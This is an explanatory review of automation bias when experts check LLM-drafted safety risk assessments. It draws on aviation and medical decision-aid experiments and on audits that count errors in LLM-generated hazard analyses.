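# Automation bias in expert review of LLM-drafted safety risk assessments

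## What a reviewer of an LLM-drafted risk assessment must catch

A safety risk assessment describes how a product or plant could hurt people, how severe and how likely each harm would be, and what its makers plan to do about it. Engineers write one for an aircraft brake, a chemical reactor or a medical pump, and revise it as the design changes. Some now start from a list drafted in minutes by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A human expert then reads, corrects and signs the draft.

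Expert review protects against errors in an LLM-drafted risk assessment only to the extent that the expert notices them. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. No study found so far has tested this directly by planting errors in an LLM-drafted hazard analysis and counting how many practising safety engineers find. Any answer has to come from related evidence, and judging how well that evidence applies requires knowing what the reviewer is supposed to catch.

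### Risk assessments and the people who write them

In its guidance on managing risks to the quality of medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of how likely and how severe the harm is. A risk rating turns those two judgements into a score so engineers can decide which hazards to deal with first.

A group usually writes the assessment. For a process plant, *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP* (Haugen and Rausand) describes a team of project, process, instrument and safety engineers plus a commissioning manager. A leader with no responsibility for the plant chairs the meetings, and a secretary fills in the worksheet. Someone then has to approve the result, since the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for such studies (IEC, 2016) includes a step for signing off the documentation. If the product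 needs certification, an independent assessment body also reads the assessment, and *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) points out that this body wants sufficient verification before it certifies anything.

Five methods come up again and again, and they produce different things for a reviewer to read.

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI in 1963. The team takes one part of a plant at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with parameters such as flow or temperature. For "no" and "flow", the team asks what happens if the flow stops. It records the results in a worksheet with a row for each deviation and columns for its causes, consequences, safeguards and required actions.

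Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part of a product or step of a process could fail and traces the effects. An extended version also assesses the severity, probability and detectability of each failure mode and gives it a relative score for ranking.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Following Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw the system as controllers and feedback loops. They then ask when it would be dangerous to give each command, withhold it, mistime it or stop it too soon. This produces a list of unsafe control actions, each traced to a hazard, and scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur.

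In hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the car industry's method, engineers place each malfunction in driving scenarios and rate the severity of the resulting harm from S0 to S3, how often the situation arises, and how well people could control it. They produce a table of hazardous events, each with an integrity level from A to D, where one applies, and a matching safety goal.

Security analysts use STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They go through a diagram of the system, ask which of the six could happen at each point, and list the threats by category.

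### From draft to signature

Researchers at Volvo Cars and several partners built an early version of the LLM workflow, a chain of six GPT-4 prompts that turns a description of a driving function into a HARA table (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024, *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*). The prompts cover, in order, malfunctions, road layouts, hazardous events, severities with a rationale, safety goals and a representative selection. Nobody may intervene while the chain runs, so the experts see only the finished table. Nouri and colleagues call the table a "version zero" for engineers to expand, modify or use for brainstorming.

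Other tools bring the engineer in sooner. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes an assistant that first drafts a description of what the system should do and waits for the engineer to correct it. The assistant then proposes hazards, which the engineer prunes and refines before it suggests ratings. LASAR, a tool from the sister institute Fraunhofer IESE, concentrates on the ratings. Its LLM proposes a value with arguments and examples, and the engineer modifies or approves it. *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2024), the paper on LASAR, justifies the human step on the grounds that LLM results are not yet reliable enough for safety documents. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the engineer dismisses the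 incorrect entries and then adds others as in a normal analysis.

Whatever the tool, the engineer has to delete wrong entries, correct flawed ones and add missing ones. The search for missing entries has no natural end, and long drafts make it harder. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used an LLM to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails and got 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 with the LLM's help. The *STPA Handbook* advises keeping to about seven to ten top-level hazards, partly because a longer list makes it harder to see what is missing.

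### An insulin pump with six errors

In a hypothetical example, a company is developing an insulin pump for home use. The pump runs on a replaceable battery and exchanges data wirelessly with the user's phone. An LLM drafts a list of 20 hazards and scores each from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood.

Seventeen of the 20 entries in the pump's draft risk assessment are sound. One is a false entry, a hazard that does not apply to the pump. Two list real hazards but give them the wrong rating. The draft also has three missing entries, which are real hazards it omits. The pump therefore has 22 real hazards, of which the draft lists 19, and the reviewer has six errors to catch.

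| Error | Kind | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock while the pump charges | False entry | The design drawings, which show no charger |
| One keystroke registers twice; severity 2 | Wrong rating | Clinical knowledge of insulin overdose |
| Blocked tube without an audible alarm; likelihood 1 | Wrong rating | Complaints about the company's previous model |
| Wrong dose when the pump sits above or below the infusion site | Missing entry | Flow tests with the pump at different heights |
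| Insulin spoils in a hot car | Missing entry | Storage limits for insulin, and how users actually travel |
| A stranger sends a dose command over the wireless link | Missing entry | A security analysis of the link |

The two hazards with wrong ratings have real counterparts. FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes a pump that registered 100 mL/hour when the user had entered 10, and pumps that gave no audible alarm for a blocked tube. In the invented draft, a user who asks for 1 unit of insulin could get 11. That overdose can kill, so a severity of 2 out of 5 is too low.

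The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. A reviewer who only checks all 20 lines can catch at most three of the six errors, a catch rate of 50%, even if every check is flawless.

A false entry is the easiest of the three kinds to settle, because the system's own documents can contradict it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues similarly define incorrect entries as ones that do not pertain to the system or its environment, or that an LLM invented. Missing a false entry mostly wastes effort, but it can also affect safety. *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products, analyses how an LLM tool that checks software requirements could fail. For false alarms, it lists rework and a potential safety impact if an engineer misinterprets the finding. For missed errors, it lists a defect discovered late in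 the product's life cycle.

Ratings are harder to judge, because the right one depends on where the product is used and by whom. In Siddique's example, a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised assembly cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning. The FDA also warns that differing perceptions of risk and badly designed scoring scales introduce subjectivity. Two competent engineers can easily rate the same hazard a point apart without either making an error. A test of reviewers therefore needs wrong ratings that conflict with facts a competent engineer would accept once shown them, as both wrong ratings in the pump draft do. Otherwise it will count honest disagreements as misses.

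The reviewer can check the other two kinds of error by comparing a sentence or number with a document, but a missing entry leaves nothing to compare. A draft that omits the hot-car hazard looks exactly like a draft for a pump that has no such hazard. To find the gap, the reviewer must think of the hazard independently and then notice that it isn't on the list.

Structured methods give reviewers some help in finding omissions. If a HAZOP worksheet has rows for "no flow" and "more flow" but none for "reverse flow", anyone who knows the guide words can see the gap. But the methods don't reveal hazards that depend on facts missing from the system description. If the description doesn't mention that people travel with their pumps, no combination of guide words will identify the hazard of a pump left in a hot car.

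The reviewer needs sources outside the draft. In its guidance for makers of infusion pumps, the FDA recommends consulting complaints, adverse event reports, recall databases and published literature on similar pumps. Its list of where hazards arise includes storage and transport, maintenance, and security breaches. *A hazard analysis for a generic insulin infusion pump* (2010), by FDA researchers, is based on consultation with manufacturers, pump users and clinicians as well as standards and adverse event reports.

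Even a diligent search of complaint files can miss a serious hazard. In February 2026 Medtronic MiniMed began warning users that its insulin pumps can deliver too much insulin when the pump is higher than the infusion site and too little when it is lower. The FDA record of the correction covers all the company's Paradigm, 600 and 700 series pumps, lists death as a possible outcome of either error, and gives device design as the cause. Medtronic MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2026) reports that, as of 9 February, the company had identified no user complaints attributable to the problem, and that the pump's own history does not capture the variation. A reviewer would have done better to check the FDA guidance for infusion pumps, which includes a pump placed much higher or much lower than the infusion site among its examples of what can cause uncontrolled or reverse flow.

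The invented draft is missing exactly three entries by stipulation, but nobody knows how many are missing from a draft for a real product. Siddique argues that no one can verify before deployment that an analysis has identified every failure that could lead to harm, because some failures are discovered only through incidents, often years later.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Researchers divide the mistakes people make with automated aids into two types. Stein (2026) applies this division to nuclear safety review in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, and it fits the pump draft well.

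A commission error is accepting or acting on something wrong in the aid's output, such as a false entry or a wrong rating. The engineer who leaves the charging hazard in the list makes one, and so does the engineer who signs off the severity of 2. An omission error is missing a problem because the output left it out, as when an engineer never thinks about pump height because the list seemed to cover everything. Stein attributes both errors to reviewers using the output in place of their own search, when it should only have supplemented it.

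Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. It takes time to develop, whereas an engineer can show automation bias on the first draft because the table looks complete and authoritative. Complacency sets in around the thirtieth draft, when the previous 29 have needed only light editing and the engineer no longer opens the design drawings. Complacency can lead to either type of error. Stein points out that a review aid that is right 95 percent of the time may have its most serious failures after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

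Two other explanations can produce the same bad review, and it is easy to mistake them for automation bias.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or idea on later judgement, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. Suppose an engineer working alone would have given the repeated keystroke a severity of 5. If the engineer sees the draft's 2, weighs the clinical evidence, and settles on 3, that is anchoring, because the engineer did the work but the draft's number lowered the result. An engineer who leaves the 2 in place without looking at any evidence shows automation bias, because the draft has replaced the work. The distinction is not always this clear, and Stein's description of commission errors includes AI findings that "anchor" reviewers.

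The other reason reviewers miss hazards is lack of knowledge. An engineer who doesn't know that height affects the flow of insulin will miss that hazard with or without a draft. The remedy is a better-informed reviewer or a second one with different experience. A warning about over-trusting AI would not help.

A single signed-off assessment rarely shows which of these was at work, but comparison groups can. If similar engineers who start from a blank page miss the height hazard just as often, the draft did not cause the misses. If engineers who believe a colleague wrote the draft stay just as close to its ratings, the draft's influence has little to do with automation. Without a blank-page group, researchers can count the errors that reviewers let through but cannot tell which ones the draft caused.

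## Experiments with alarms and rule-based decision aids

In the late 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave the same monitoring task to people with an imperfect automated aid and to people with no aid. A single signed-off assessment cannot provide this comparison. Their work, and most of what followed it, concerns warning messages, alarms and one-line diagnoses, which are far simpler than an LLM draft. Because the aids were simple, the experimenters knew exactly when an aid was wrong and could count the people who noticed.

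### The same task with and without an aid

*Automation*, the final report to NASA by Skitka's group, describes an experiment that appeared in a journal in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each sat at a simplified cockpit display and used a joystick to keep a marker continuously on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds and then reset, so a student looking elsewhere could miss the event. The eight trials, each just over eight minutes long, contained 100 of these events.

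For half the students, one corner of the screen showed an aid that announced events and named the button to press. It resembled a rule-based aid, but the experimenters had scripted its messages. They warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

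Students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 41%. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time. Only one of them followed no wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same three percentages. In one place, Skitka's report gives the detection rate for unannounced events with the aid as 65%, but its averages imply 59%, and only 59% fits the totals.

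| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the third row is the total minus the other figures. The table shows why automation bias is easy to overlook. Students with the aid scored five points higher overall, so anyone judging the aid by total score would reasonably have recommended it. The harm occurred in 12 of the 100 events, and nobody can find it without knowing which 12.

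The students with the aid guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain why they failed to look at the gauges. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). An engineer who says in a survey that LLM drafts need careful checking may therefore not be checking them carefully.

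### Pilots and a false fire warning

Undergraduates earning course credit have little at stake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that five indicators besides the computer's warning message could show an engine fire. The warning system then falsely reported a fire during the flight.

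Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

By the pilots' own stated rule, the shutdown was a mistake. It could be defended on the grounds that ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing one engine unnecessarily, but the pilots did not make that argument. This experiment had no group flying without the warning system, but that matters less for a commission error, because a pilot with normal gauges and no alert has no reason to touch the engine. Aviation Today also mentions a separate study with a comparison group, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists.

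Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been present. They were not necessarily lying. A fire warning normally comes with other signs of fire, and pilots who saw the warning misremembered seeing those signs too. So when a reviewer signs an assessment and sincerely states that the evidence supported a rating, the statement is weak proof that the reviewer looked at the evidence.

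### Crews and accountability

Skitka's group tested whether a second person catches what the first one misses. They gave the same cockpit task to 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, and the pairs did no better. Across all conditions, students averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify each instruction. Students who had learned specifically about omission and commission errors made fewer commission errors (2.59, compared with 3.84 after the usual training) but just as many omission errors.

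The crew result is weak evidence about the effect of an independent second reviewer, because both students watched the same screen with the same aid, and the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems at the same time. The setup is closer to two engineers reviewing an LLM draft together in a meeting while one of them answers email.

The effects of accountability were less consistent. In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students they would have to answer for their results. According to *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, making students responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions reduced automation bias. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on the professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have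 been more careful to begin with.

### Why people miss what the aid gets wrong

A pilot who obeys a false fire warning may not have looked at the other indicators, or may have seen that they were normal and believed the computer anyway. Putting the evidence in front of people helps only when the problem is that they don't look.

Skitka's group tried to separate the two with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer showed a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to turn off. They did this 18 times with different reliabilities. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed the more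 reliable source. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also showed no general preference for the computer.

Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look for contrary evidence. The scenario results fit this explanation well, but the students were choosing between two options on paper, with nothing else to do and a conflict they couldn't overlook. After the 2000 accountability experiment, the same researchers took a more mixed view, that people fail to take in other information and also partly believe the aid has better judgement.

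The car and nuclear scenarios provided another explanation for some commission errors. When one source indicated a need for action and the other did not, students tended to act, especially if doing nothing could be dangerous. That preference makes a pilot more likely to act on a false alarm. An engineer who accepts a wrong severity score leaves the draft unchanged, so this part of the effect may not carry over to reviewing risk assessments.

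Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. In one experiment they review, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated engine monitor at the same time. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants. For others, it alternated every ten minutes between handling about 88% and about 56% of engine faults. People with the constant monitor detected only about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for people with the variable one. When supervising the monitor was their only task, people caught nearly all of its failures.

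Checking therefore collapsed only when the aid behaved consistently and something else needed the person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people shift their attention from an aid that has been working to tasks that seem to need it more. Most skipped checks have no bad consequences because the aid was right, so people learn that skipping is safe. They see complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention. Their account also covers people who look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows.

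Error counts can't show whether someone checked, so Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking directly. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the simulation recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. People generally opened fewer readings than they needed to verify it, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a false diagnosis. But many people who under-checked still avoided the error, so a run of good outcomes can hide a good deal of inadequate review.

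### Aids that give a doctor one answer

A doctor using a decision aid is closer to an expert reviewer, because the doctor has the evidence at hand, is trained to interpret it, and usually has more than ten seconds to decide. The aid gives one answer, which the doctor can accept or reject.

Machines that record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG) often print a suggested diagnosis on the page. These machines traditionally use rule-based programs that apply fixed criteria to the recording. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003), doctors in training read ECGs with and without the suggested diagnosis. On ECGs where the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy was 48% with it and 57% without it.

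Physicians also miss ECG software errors outside experiments. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong in 89 of them. Physicians caught about 60% of these errors but left 36 uncorrected, and 12 patients received inappropriate blood-thinning treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. These figures are valuable because the errors arose in routine care, but without a comparison group of clinicians working unaided, they can't show how many of the clinicians' mistakes the software caused.

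Electronic prescribing systems also use rules, for example to warn that two drugs interact. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe in a simulated system in which the researchers controlled whether the alerts were correct. When the system failed to warn about a real problem, omission errors were 24.5 to 33.3 percentage points more common than with no alerts, depending on the scenario. When it raised a false alert, between 52% and 66% of students made the commission error. This is one of the better designs in the literature because it measures both kinds of error on the same task and compares omissions with an unaided condition.

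The largest effects come from breast imaging. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system that the researchers had in fact made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

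The higher figure in each of these pairs is accuracy with good advice. Without any suggestion, the radiologists might have scored somewhere in between. A drop of 60 points therefore combines the benefit of a right suggestion with the harm of a wrong one, and is not comparable with the nine points in the ECG experiment.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately hospital clinicians identified the causes of patients' acute breathing failure with and without AI. One AI model was deliberately biased to simulate a model that had learned a false pattern. Its predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The loss was 9.1 points when the predictions came with explanations, so the explanations prevented few of the errors.

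Wrong advice caused a loss of around ten points among people qualified to reject it, a more moderate estimate than the mammogram figures suggest. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) pooled comparable studies in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare, and found an effect of a similar order of magnitude, with wrong advice raising the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

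Expertise helps, though less than one would hope. In the mammogram experiment, the least and most experienced of the three groups scored within three points of each other when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the gap grew to about 26 points, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong. A manager who compared a junior and a senior reviewer only on good drafts would therefore see no reason to pay for the senior one.

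Other research on experience is mixed. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, describes evidence that people rely on technology less as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but also that familiarity with the technology makes them less alert and more willing to doubt their instincts. These findings can both be true, because knowing the subject and being used to the tool are different kinds of experience. A senior safety engineer who has worked with the same drafting tool for a year has both. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in novices and experts alike, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, adds that interface design can contribute to bias even in highly trained pilots.

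Workload is the most commonly named cause of automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the things that make the bias worse. The engine-monitor experiment supports this, since people who had only one task caught nearly everything. But Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and found automation bias in single tasks too, usually in diagnosis, where checking the answer was mentally demanding. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the size of the effect. An engineer who reviews a draft without distractions or time pressure could therefore still be affected.

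The effort needed to check the aid's advice may be the common factor in these results. The effect disappeared in Skitka's written scenarios, where the contrary evidence was in the same paragraph as the computer's advice. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental effort that the task demands. However, people can still miss events when checking is easy. In the cockpit experiment, the gauges were on the same screen as the aid and students could have checked them with a glance, but the joystick task kept competing for their attention, and students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce.

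A more reliable aid gives people more reason to stop checking it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The review adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which is the situation closest to a missing entry in a drafted risk assessment.

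The 2026 review *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites findings that automation bias is especially strong when cases are ambiguous or rare, when time is short, and when the interface makes it easy to accept the default. Hazard analysis involves many ambiguous cases and rare events.

Experiments have found automation bias in both students and professionals, in aviation and in medicine. The evidence on its proposed causes and remedies is much less consistent. Externally imposed accountability reduced the bias in students but not in pilots. Reviews report that complexity affects it, but complexity made no difference among prescribers. In the crew experiment, explicit instructions to verify had no effect.

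### How much of this is bias

Suppose an alarm is right 99 times in 100 and checking it takes ten minutes. Someone who stops checking will eventually miss an error, but stopping may still have been sensible. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs the time and effort of the check. A missed error by itself shows only that the person did not check that time.

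Around 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that research on complacency can't show that people check too little unless it compares them with how often an ideal monitor would check. Few experiments make this comparison. The process-plant experiment comes closer than most, because its designers knew which readings a person had to open to verify a diagnosis. Even there, a reading could be necessary for certainty without that certainty being worth the effort.

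The cockpit figures give the objection some support. On average, each event that the aid got right added about 0.13 of a correct response, and each one that it missed or got wrong removed about 0.52. If people behaved the same way whatever the aid's reliability, it would have done more good than harm as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. It failed on 12 in 100, so a student trying to maximise the number of correct button presses could reasonably have relied on it.

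But that calculation counts every event equally, which a safety assessment cannot do, because describing nineteen hazards well does not make up for leaving out the one that kills someone. For an engineer, the possible harm is often so great that even a small chance of error justifies a long check. The pilots' case is also harder to excuse on these grounds, since they had said what evidence they needed before acting and then acted without it. So relying on a good aid may be reasonable in general but wrong for entries where an undetected error would be lethal. The objection changes what one should call the behaviour, but the errors are still in the document.

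Another weakness is that most of the tightly controlled flight experiments used students, who risked only a poor score. Studies of pilots, radiologists and hospital clinicians show that professionals are also susceptible to automation bias, but those participants judged one alarm or one patient at a time rather than reviewing a table of hazards with a week to finish.

Wrong advice was also unusually common in these experiments. The aid failed on 12% of events in the cockpit experiment, and 30% of the mammogram suggestions were wrong after the initial set, which was meant to build credibility. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021) reports a trial at a Japanese university hospital in which a machine-learning aid gave physicians a list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers chose cases so that half the lists omitted the correct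 diagnosis. By contrast, the ECG software in the Swedish clinics was wrong in 9% of the cases it flagged.

Frequent errors in an experiment exaggerate the total harm, because people meet far more bad advice than they would at work. But they also give people more chances to discover that the aid is unreliable and start checking, so the catch rate for each error may be higher in the laboratory than it would be at work. Even so, Parasuraman's constant-reliability group, whose monitor kept failing at a steady rate, missed two-thirds of the failures.

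Lyell and Coiera also complain that studies report automation bias in very different ways, and that few test whether the errors are significantly more common than in a control group. Some of the errors that researchers have attributed to automation bias may therefore have come from ordinary difficulty with the task or from ignorance.

### What to expect from any new aid

The experiments yield predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. The predictions apply to any aid that is right most of the time, but it is a separate question whether LLM drafts are similar enough to the aids tested for the predictions to hold.

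- **Better on average, worse where the aid is wrong.** People with the aid should outperform people without it overall, and do worse than them on the items it gets wrong or leaves out. For the insulin pump, engineers given the 20-line draft might produce a better list than colleagues starting from a blank page, yet be less likely to think of pump height.
- **General warnings should do little for omissions.** Telling people that the aid is fallible, or training them about automation bias, may reduce the wrong outputs they accept. It should not much improve their search for what the aid left out. A second person who looks at the same output should not help much either.
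- **Checking should decline after a steady run of correct outputs.** The decline should be steepest when other work competes for attention. The thirtieth draft is a better test than the first.
- **Evidence that is easy to see should help most with wrong entries.** If the clinical data on overdose sits next to the severity score, more reviewers should notice that a 2 is too low. If catch rates stay the same when checking becomes almost free, then people are discounting the evidence, and Skitka's explanation is wrong for that aid.
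- **Experts should catch more errors than novices, and still miss many.** The difference should be small or invisible on outputs that are correct, so a fair test of reviewers has to include errors.

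## Audits of the errors in LLM-drafted hazard and threat lists

The harm an inattentive reviewer does depends on how many errors the draft contains. Skitka's group knew exactly how often their cockpit aid failed. Nobody has equally firm figures for LLM drafts, but since 2023 researchers have audited such drafts by giving a model a description of a system and comparing the hazards or threats it lists with a reference list or with experts' judgement.

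Drafts by models from 2023 and 2024 contained many false or faulty entries, which made up most of the draft in one audit. Fewer audits cover later models. In those audits, the drafts had better technical content, but they also skipped steps, omitted threats and included details that may be inconsistent with each other. These problems are harder to notice than a plainly false entry.

### The first ChatGPT drafts

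In one of the earliest and most detailed audits, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater. Each question was whether a command could cause a particular dangerous event if the controller gave it at the wrong time or not at all. Diemert and Weber, both experienced users of STPA, then classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

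Siddique quotes the headline result that 64% of the answers contained useful information, but this is a low bar, because an answer qualified if any of its words were useful. By the same test, 59% of the answers contained something incorrect, so at least 23% contained both. The share of incorrect words is more informative. It rose from 11% for the simplest version of the heater to 17% for the next and 36% for the most complex, which was still only a water tank with some valves and a second feedback loop.

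Some of the incorrect statements supported correct conclusions. When asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water, ChatGPT correctly answered no, but its stated reason was that the valve does not affect the water's temperature. This is false because the incoming water cools the tank. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have accepted a false claim about the system, which could cause errors in later entries.

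Diemert and Weber also found that reading ChatGPT's explanations, including the wrong ones, made them think harder and led them to points that ChatGPT had not raised. But they were studying each answer word by word, and a reviewer who skims may not get the same benefit.

Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that the prompts in that study supplied only one control action at a time, so the model never received a description of the whole system. Some of the errors may therefore have come from how the researchers prompted it.

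Other early studies reached similar conclusions without such exact counts. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for an STPA of an emergency braking system and of a scheme for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT could be inadequate without human intervention because of its reliability problems. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses on their own and found weaknesses in both, though ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive.

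An entry can also describe a real problem but not fit the analysis method. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) reproduces a session in which someone uploaded the STPA Handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the hazards met the handbook's definition. A typical one, "Thermal Control System Malfunction", does happen on satellites, but in STPA a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, and a failed component is only one possible cause. An engineer who starts from a list of broken parts is likely to overlook the accidents STPA is meant to find, in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

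The invented insulin pump draft, with 17 sound entries out of 20, is much better than most of these.

### Drafts that resemble an expert's

The highest error rate comes from a HAZOP study, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026). Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and prompt, then compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so they are older than the publication date suggests.

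All four models scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet, so even if 37% were valid, about 22 per worksheet would have been invalid.

HAZOP worksheets repeat the same guide words, equipment names and stock phrases, which probably explains much of the similarity. A reviewer who judges a draft by whether it reads like a good worksheet relies on the same cue and could make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues also found that the proposed safeguards relied heavily on procedures, so a draft can have a safeguard in every row and still depend too much on people following instructions.

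By 2025 the technical content had improved. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents at a nuclear power plant, each starting with a burst tube in a steam generator. Claude then used IDHEAS-ECA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for assessing human error, to analyse how the operators might fail. Two experts in the method annotated the analysis.

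Claude described realistic plant behaviour and listed six ways in which the operators could fail. The experts did not call any of the six incorrect, but they said the list was too finely divided. Two of the actions affect each other, and analysts commonly treat them as one. The experts also found that the draft:

- skipped the account of the accident, the timeline and the task analysis that have to come first;
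- borrowed terms from other methods and misused this method's own codes;
- counted some working conditions as improving performance, though the method recognises only neutral and harmful ones;
- drew conclusions about the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability.

A specialist in the method can spot these faults because the method prescribes the steps and terms, while an engineer who knows the plant but uses the method only occasionally could easily miss them.

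Hildebrandt and Arigi also noticed that the draft gave one pressure at which emergency cooling starts and another at which the main steam lines close, and that the two may come from different plant designs. Such a mismatch is hard for anyone to see because each figure is plausible on its own, so a reviewer who checks one line at a time would accept both. The researchers had given Claude no plant documents, which made such mismatches more likely than they would be at a company that supplies its own drawings.

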